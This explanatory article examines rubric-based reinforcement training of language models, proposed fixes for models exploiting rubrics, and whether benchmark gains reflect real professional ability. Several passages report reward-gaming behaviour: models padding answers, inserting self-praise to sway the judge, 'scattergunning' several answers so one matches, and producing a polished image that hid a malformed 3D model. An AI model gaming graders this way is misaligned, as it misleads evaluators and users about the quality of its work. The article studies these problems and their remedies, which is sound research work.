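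The comparison without rubrics was not entirely neutral, because the panel's instructions put the trained model's style at a disadvantage. They listed the first five qualities in the table and emphasised factual correctness. Under them, an answer that listed many items and got several wrong had to score lower than a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but no physicians compared the answers, so patients or doctors might have valued the extra completeness more.

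The conflict was also milder on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and 22.5 per cent of the weight concerns things to avoid. On the 718 questions where both methods produced a clear winner, the panel preferred the trained model on 68 per cent when it judged with the criteria, but preferred the original model on 57 per cent when it judged without them. This fits the idea that rubrics need more penalties, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by adding penalties and training again. Ratings also fell less when the marking was better. In medicine, one panel member's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the marker and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science the falls were 1.65 and 0.31.

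### Stopping in time

If the work improves and then gets worse, the simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak. The training judge can't identify the peak, because its scores keep rising. Having three expensive models mark every criterion at every checkpoint would identify it, but would add to the cost of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the model in training. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubrics tend to reward, and when it stops rising, further training has probably stopped helping. In all four runs, the signal's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. But the signal only measures progress towards what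 the rubrics reward, so it would not detect the problem with the nine-page memo.

### Training on part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) try to make shortcuts less rewarding by removing a random selection of the criteria, usually 30 or 50 per cent, before calculating the reward at each training step. They score all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores are comparable, and make a new selection at the next step. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways still tends to score higher.

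The mathematics is simple before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If each criterion has a probability *f* of removal, an answer's average lead over its group shrinks by the factor 1 − *f*, which makes no difference because every answer's lead shrinks equally. What changes is the variance:

variance = f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²dₖ²

Here wₖ is a criterion's weight and dₖ is the difference between the answer's mark on it and the group's average mark. Squaring makes the variance largest when an answer's lead comes from a single heavily weighted criterion. This noise should make a model learn narrow tricks more slowly than broad improvements, though the researchers treat this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

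They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested them on different questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, which costs 20 times as much. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, removing half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine. In medicine, removing 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse, possibly because it concentrated training on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

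The medical gains are unreliable, because the largest one disappeared in a second run. The 4-billion-parameter model first averaged 26.2 per cent with half the criteria removed, 3.0 points above the 23.2 per cent it averaged with all of them kept, but the second run with half removed averaged 23.1 per cent. The science gains seem more reliable because they appeared at all three model sizes, though each came from a single run.

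Dropout also slowed the decline in quality but did not prevent it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have kept a score of 67.5 per cent, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. A developer who can occasionally check the model with a better judge may gain more from stopping early than from dropout, and could use both.

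Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which make dropout less effective. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a one in two chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. The 2.8-point gain was over the weaker of the two repeated medical runs of ordinary dropout, and the stronger run beat Block Dropout.

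Randomly removing criteria is risky when a professional rubric is short. Dropping half of the employment rubric would leave three criteria. If a step kept only A, C and D, draft 2 would get full marks despite its invented case. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could protect some criteria from removal, but haven't tested this. Dropping criteria also can't add one that the rubric is missing. The tests used rubrics throughout, so they don't show whether dropout makes answers more concise or relevant.

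### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* deals with missing criteria more directly, by having one model attack a rubric with bad answers and another repair it. The revised rubrics were less accurate when the attacking model didn't write deliberately bad answers. With the full method, they led to the right choice between two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent when the model only described possible faults and 72.8 per cent when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate fault. The rubrics also stayed short, at between four and five criteria on one group of tests, so the improvement didn't come from making them longer.

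The repaired rubrics also worked better in training. The researchers wrote rubrics for 2,000 ordinary chatbot requests, used them to train three small Qwen models and measured each model in five ways. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 cases. The two exceptions were comparisons that did not adjust for length or style, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result when the researchers adjusted for them. This is modest evidence that the repaired rubrics encouraged less padding.

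The method can only find faults that the attacking model identifies. It also depends on another model to confirm that an answer is bad, and a mistake by that model can add a wrong requirement to the rubric. For the nine-page memo, the attacking model would have to recognise buried advice as a serious fault, as an employment lawyer would because she knows how employers read memos.

### Telling an excellent memo from a good one

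A rubric can also fail because several good memos all get full marks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes among the highest-scoring answers do the most damage. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the model ends up producing each answer with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward/β)

where β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. If β is 0.2, a reward of 0.5 multiplies an answer's original probability by about 12, and a reward of 1 multiplies it by about 148, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Wrongly giving a mediocre memo top marks is therefore much worse than ranking two poor memos in the wrong order. In an idealised calculation, a reward that ranked only the best 10 per cent of answers correctly still came close to the ideal result after moderate training.

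To rank the best answers more accurately, the researchers collect answers from several strong models and score them with the current rubric. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers and turns their differences into new or sharper criteria, and the process repeats. If two memos get full marks but only one addresses when the employer decided on the dismissal, GPT-4.1 might add a criterion for that.

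This is the only one of the five remedies whose main tests include finance. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a pre-trained model, on 1,147 finance questions and tested it on PRBench's finance tasks.

| Rubric used in training | Wins against Qwen3-8B | PRBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's first draft | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Refined with one pair of better answers | 42.2% | 0.284 |
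| Refined with four pairs of better answers | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| Refined with four pairs from a wider range of models | 49.6% | 0.302 |

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so the second column partly measures how well the trained model learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the effect of refining the rubrics. The PRBench score is better evidence about finance because professionals wrote its criteria. It rose by about 3 points, which is useful but much less impressive.

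The method can also miss good answers that the current rubric scores low, because it uses that rubric to choose which two answers to compare. A memo that made an excellent case for going ahead with the dismissal would lose the 6 points for criterion B. It would probably never reach the final pair, so GPT-4.1 could not learn from it.

### Changing the criteria during training

Rubric writers can't anticipate every habit that a model will pick up later. Huang and colleagues, for example, found that models added sentences praising their own answers, which could persuade the judge that the advice was relevant.

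Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria as a model develops habits that raise its score without improving its work. At each step they pair answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version, usually eight pairs for each question. Another model, o3-mini, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. It then removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria to add to the human-written ones.

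In one paper's example, a question asks about testing for carbon dioxide, and the rubric only checks whether the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which the researchers consider useful, and another adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. The original rubric gives both full marks, but comparing them can reveal the difference. The researchers also prove that the error in each training update can't exceed a limit proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding the right criteria lowers this limit, but the proof doesn't rule out harm from adding wrong ones.

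Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on general and science questions with human-written rubrics. Adding extra criteria improved results by up to 8 per cent compared with the original rubrics alone. The tests included GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, so not all of them depended on pleasing a judge. The weakness is that o3-mini decides which differences matter. In a legal memo, it might reward a reassuring tone that a lawyer would consider reckless.

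*MetaRubric* instead clarifies existing criteria while trying to keep their meaning. Fan and Yoon also have the judge give each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so a passing mention should earn little even if the judge sets the first score too high. They also train on pairs of questions that differ in one important fact, similar to the two versions of the dismissal, one with evidence from before the complaint and one with evidence from after it.

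The reward then includes a penalty for padding. Leaving aside a cap on unsupported claims and a separate reward for answers from which a small model can recover key facts, it is:

reward = rubric score × (1 + Q) / 2

Q is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. If the nine-page memo had a Q of 0.2, its reward would fall from 0.92 to 0.55. Draft 1, with a Q of 0.9, would fall only from 0.69 to 0.66, so it would earn a higher reward than the memo. Of the five remedies, this one addresses the decline in conciseness most directly, though it still relies on a model to recognise padding.

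After each stage of training, models propose clearer wording for criteria that have caused mistakes. A revision takes effect only if it brings the marks closer to those of a reference panel and a check confirms that its meaning hasn't changed. The method also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails.

On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, *MetaRubric* beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points across three models. On the accuracy part of HealthBench's hardest questions, it gained 2.5 to 3.2 points. Other training algorithms that kept the rubric fixed came much closer to *MetaRubric*. With Qwen3-8B, one of them reached 76.6 per cent on PubMedQA, against 76.8 for *MetaRubric*. Each result comes from one training run, so a difference that small is weak evidence that *MetaRubric* is better.

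During training, the models revised 45.2 per cent of the physicians' criteria from HealthBench. This doesn't make the final versions a better medical standard. When Fan and Yoon retrained Qwen3-4B from the start with the final rubrics, it scored 9.0 per cent on the hard questions, barely above the 8.8 it scored with no training. The full method, which revises the rubrics during training, reached 13.0. The revisions seem to have helped mainly by targeting the mistakes the model was making at the time, so another developer who bought the finished rubrics from a data company couldn't expect the same gain.

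### What the remedies ask of experts

All five remedies are designed to run without further expert work once training has a starting rubric. Most of them use models for work that experts could do.

| Remedy | Who writes or revises criteria | Fields in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| *Rubric Dropout* | Nobody; it removes existing ones at random | Medicine, science |
| *Rubric Armor* | Models, from the first draft onwards | General questions, mathematics, coding, safety |
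| *Chasing the Tail* | GPT-4.1, from the first draft onwards | General questions, health, finance |
| Rezaei and colleagues | People write the first version and o3-mini adds to it | General questions, science |
| *MetaRubric* | Models revise an existing rubric, which physicians wrote for HealthBench | Medicine |

*Rubric Dropout* needs no extra expert time, and Rezaei and colleagues' method adds to what experts have written. *Rubric Armor* and *Chasing the Tail* can replace the expert, since a model writes even the first draft of the rubric. Replacing the expert saves the most money, but then nobody involved knows which omissions are dangerous in practice.

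Experts could take over the parts of these methods that depend most on judgement. A lawyer could write the bad memo that gets full marks, or compare the two strongest memos in place of GPT-4.1. She could also review the criteria that a model adds during training, although she could only read a sample, because the model adds new ones at every step. Adding more penalties would also take her time, because she would have to think of faults that no draft has shown yet.

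No lawyers or finance professionals graded a trained model's work for the main results on these remedies. The finance results rely on GPT-4.1's choices and on scores against PRBench's criteria. Scale AI's researchers contributed to four of the six studies, and all six trained Qwen models with no more than 32 billion parameters. Scale sells rubrics, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problems that Mahmoud and colleagues found, but it benefits if developers believe they can be fixed.

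In a direct test, employment lawyers would compare memos the model wrote before and after training, without seeing the rubric or knowing which memo was which. At GDPval's pace, 200 comparisons would take somewhat more than 200 hours, far less than experts spent on ProfBench's 80 tasks.

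## Whether the gains carry over to professional work

If employment lawyers preferred the memos a model wrote after training, its developer would know that the memos had improved, but the model might have learned only what lawyers like to see in a memo about retaliation. Developers make broader claims. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its flagship model, OpenAI says the model handles the most demanding professional work with unmatched "speed, accuracy, and judgment."

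A convincing test of judgement would give the model work unlike its training tasks and have professionals assess its answers without a rubric. For example, a developer could ask a model trained on employment memos to advise a tenant in a shop lease dispute who must act today or lose the premises. A model that had only learned that cautious memos earn points would tell the tenant to wait.

Tests on new tasks with the same kind of rubric are the weakest evidence that the gains carry over, because a model can do well on them by learning what rubric writers reward. Blind comparisons, in which professionals judge work without knowing who or what produced it, avoid that problem. Tests on whole projects from real commissions come closer to what a client needs, and the best evidence would be what happened to clients who used the work. This order is only rough, since a law firm would learn more from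 a blind comparison of memos than from a test on whole animation projects.

### New tasks with similar rubrics

When Akyürek and colleagues published PRBench in November 2025, they tested 20 models. The best scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, and 0.39 and 0.37 on the hard subsets. These scores are out of date because developers have since replaced the models. The hard subsets were the half of the tasks on which these same 20 models had done worst, so the low scores there were partly a result of how the tasks were selected. GPT-5 did best in both fields on handling uncertainty, the category closest to judgement, although some criteria in that category only require a grader to count assumptions.

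Models scored higher on APEX, Mercor's test of professional tasks. In *The AI Productivity Index*, Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) used 400 unpublished cases from banking, consulting, law and primary care, and GPT-5 came first with 67.0 per cent. GPT-5 still led in December, when the best score in law was 77.9 per cent, according to Mercor (2025).

The agent version of APEX is closer to office work. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) put models in 33 simulated workplaces, each with an average of 166 files and software such as email and spreadsheets. The 480 tasks would take a professional one to two hours on average. Each rubric has only about four criteria, and a model has to meet all of them to pass, so meeting minor criteria can't make up for missing the main point.

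When the benchmark launched in January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0 per cent of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no model passed more than 13.4 per cent on all eight.

The judge model matched experts on 98.5 per cent of 747 marks. This agreement is unusually high, partly because many tasks have narrow answers. One task is to give a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, and 422 of the 480 tasks require only a message in reply. Finding the right figure among 166 files can be hard, but checking it takes little judgement.

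Mercor later found that models were raising their scores by giving several answers where the files supported only one. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. The rubrics checked only whether the correct information was present, so one right answer among several was enough. They point out that a banker wouldn't usually submit one valuation using the median and another using the mean and leave the client to choose.

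A revised test released in September has 240 clarified tasks, a warning against scattergunning, and a judge that gives it no credit. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68.6 per cent, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4 per cent. The rise from 24.0 per cent doesn't measure how much models improved, because the tasks, instructions and judge all changed. Models are still inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent in the September results, passed only 56.3 per cent of the tasks on all four attempts.

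In the revised test, Mercor put some of the client's preferences in old emails and other files, and told the models that useful context might be there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the communications in 93.1 per cent of its runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15 per cent, even though searching improved their results considerably. Knowing when to look for more information is part of professional judgement. But a lawyer can't count on the missing information being somewhere in the files, as it always was in this test.

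### Blind comparison with professionals' work

In OpenAI's GDPval, experts choose between a model's work and a professional's without a rubric. Patwardhan and colleagues collected these choices on 220 tasks for the launch results in October 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 came first, and the experts rated 47.6 per cent of its work as good as or better than the professional's.

A win didn't always mean the model had made a better professional decision. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, for instance, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Presentation also affected the results. Claude was especially good at layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

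No newer GDPval results from human graders have turned up. Mercor lists scores for five later models on the public tasks and on its own held-out extension of the test, but doesn't say who or what graded the models' work.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extension | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 points |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 points |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 points |
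| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 points |

Every model did worse on Mercor's tasks. This could mean that developers had tuned their models to the public tasks, or that Mercor's are harder. Harder tasks alone wouldn't easily explain why Fable 5 came last on the public tasks and first on Mercor's extension, but the models may also have different strengths. Either way, a score above 80 per cent on the public tasks is weak evidence of how a model will do on new ones.

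### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 complete freelance projects. The researchers, from Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, bought most of the projects from freelancers who had already completed them. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators compared each model's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

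The researchers first tried writing a rubric for each project. They found that work could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design, so they switched to an overall judgement. Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 per cent of the time, but nearly every project failed, so they would have agreed on most of them by chance.

When the benchmark launched, the best system, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, Opus 4.8 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's score as 16.1 per cent and explains that evaluators had assessed only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 would still have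 scored 14.6 per cent if it had failed all the remaining projects.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with a judge model, which it tuned to match human results for earlier models. But the judge gave GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 success rates of 17.9 and 18.8 per cent, more than double what people gave them. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch.

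These results provide little evidence about legal or financial advice, because much of the work is in design, architecture, video and audio. They also don't measure how well the work serves clients, since the evaluators imagined a reasonable client and no client received the models' work. PRBench, APEX and GDPval didn't give models' work to clients either, so none of them can show what happens when someone relies on a model's advice.

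### What caused the improvement

Newer models do better on most of these tests, but that doesn't show that rubrics caused the improvement. Between versions, a developer may change the pre-training data, the model's size, several kinds of post-training and the tools the model can use, and outsiders see only the combined result.

Some gains don't require any training. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points with a prompt telling it to check its work carefully. For the latest Remote Labor Index results, the Center for AI Safety gave models more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second model to criticise their drafts. The center says the second model improved results, so part of the rise in scores from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent may have come from the new set-up.

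In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that models mostly improved gradually and broadly, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. This pattern is compatible with rubrics from data companies being the main cause, but also with other explanations. Gains caused mainly by rubrics might be larger in the occupations that developers pay for most, but they could also be broad, because developers buy tasks in many occupations and training in one may help in others.

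Mercor (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to isolating the cause. The company Applied Compute trained models on 874 Mercor tasks set in 50 simulated workplaces, using reinforcement learning without first training them by imitation. It then tested whether the gains carried over to APEX-Agents, which shares no tasks or workplaces with the training set.

Comparing a model before and after this training rules out most other explanations for an improvement. But Mercor supplied both the training tasks and the test, and a judge model marks the test against Mercor's rubrics. The experiment can therefore show whether a model gets better at new tasks from the same supplier, but not whether a lawyer at another firm would prefer the trained model's work.

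To test whether the gains carry over to professional work, professionals would have to compare the work of two models without knowing which model produced which. The models would have to be identical except that one was trained on rubric scores and the other by another method, and the comparison would have to include kinds of work that neither was trained on. The HealthBench experiment used a judge model instead of professionals. A search, though not exhaustive, found no study that used human professionals as judges.

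### What a short task leaves out

Even that study would miss some of a professional's job if it used micro-tasks. Suppose the employer who wants to dismiss an employee is a lawyer's real client. The table compares parts of the lawyer's work for that client with what happens in the tests.

| Part of the job | In the dismissal case | In the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the real question | The employer asks about dismissal but mainly wants to end a feud between the employee and her manager | APEX-Agents requests state what the model must produce |
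| Asking the client | The lawyer phones to find out when the employer decided to dismiss her | APEX-Agents instructions forbid requests for clarification |
| Coping with missing facts | Nobody kept the appraisals | APEX-Agents files contain everything the task requires |
| Following changed instructions | The employee resigns while the lawyer is writing the memo | GDPval tasks consist of one request and one submission |
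| Taking responsibility | The lawyer has to defend her advice if the employee sues | Nobody acts on the work |

When professionals built the APEX-Agents workplaces, one member of each team played the customer. The models get the files the team produced, but they can't ask the customer anything.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this kind of help matters by cutting GDPval requests to an average of 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. GDPval also excludes tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, which rules out much of what lawyers mean by judgement. The Remote Labor Index likewise leaves out work that requires a team or contact with the client.

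Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect models to become more useful in practice as their scores on these tests improve, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that a model could do a whole job. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* makes a similar point about GDPval. Models seemed to do less well in occupations where people build relationships slowly or have to work out what a client really wants.

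Vidgen and colleagues also surveyed 227 lawyers, consultants and financial analysts about their working time. Core professional work took up 47 per cent of it, while meetings and other communication took 28 per cent. Core work also included some client contact, which took up about a tenth of lawyers' core time.

None of this shows that models are bad at the missing parts. A model can also be useful without doing them, because a lawyer can speak to the client herself, turn the problem into a clear request and give that to the model. She is still responsible for the work, so she has to spend time checking it.

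Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the effect. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a GDPval task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 needed about 4 minutes and won 39 per cent of the comparisons. If the professional tries the model once and redoes every task it loses, the average time is:

4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The model works about 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it saves only 11 per cent of her time. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5 per cent of comparisons, she would have been quicker working alone. Stronger models should save more. These figures are calculated rather than measured in a workplace, and they leave out the harm from disastrous mistakes. Other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost and most often called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 3 per cent of their ratings were "catastrophic", a category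 that includes giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud.

### How much work the tests cover

Most occupations have hardly any tests of this kind. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* used a language model to match the prompts in 29 benchmarks to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. It found that 208 of 923 occupations have a task matched to at least five prompts.

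That figure overstates how much of the work the benchmarks test, because an occupation can count as covered on the basis of a single task. O*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers, including drafting contracts, presenting evidence in court and supervising assistants, and five prompts about contracts would be enough for lawyers to count as covered. Coverage by task is much lower, with 924 of 18,797 tasks covered, or about 5 per cent. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 per cent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

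Benchmarks are more likely to cover occupations with large total wages, so they cover lawyers' work heavily but barely cover the work of legal secretaries and court clerks. They cover 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

Mercor calls these figures provisional. Its list of benchmarks is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is. Mercor also left out tests that the best models have nearly mastered and tests in which models only give answers or advice rather than carry out work. The second exclusion seems to rule out HealthBench and PRBench, so the map may understate how much testing exists in medicine, law and finance.

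### When the seller of the data publishes the test

Mercor, which publishes APEX and the benchmark map, also sells training data. The menu on its *Model releases* page lists "Off-the-shelf data" alongside the APEX tests. Scale AI, another seller of training data, published PRBench, helped create the Remote Labor Index and runs the index's human evaluations.

Companies that sell expert data can benefit from either good or bad results. Low scores suggest that developers need more of the data, and higher scores after a purchase suggest that it worked. A map of untested occupations can also show these companies what to sell next. Their commercial interest doesn't mean that the results are wrong. Mercor withheld or removed the scores of models that gave many answers in the hope that one would match the rubric, and in explaining why, it revealed a weakness in its own rubrics. It also published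 the APEX-Agents tasks, rubrics, reference answers and software, so other researchers can check its marking.

Publishing all of this also lets developers train on it. Vidgen and colleagues note that the share of criteria a model meets can be more informative for training than whether it passed. Even a developer that avoids the published tasks may have bought others from Mercor, and its model could do better on APEX because it has learned Mercor's conventions. Outsiders can't check for this, because the purchased tasks are confidential. A developer could check by also testing its model on tasks from a company that supplied none of its training data, with graders who work for neither company.
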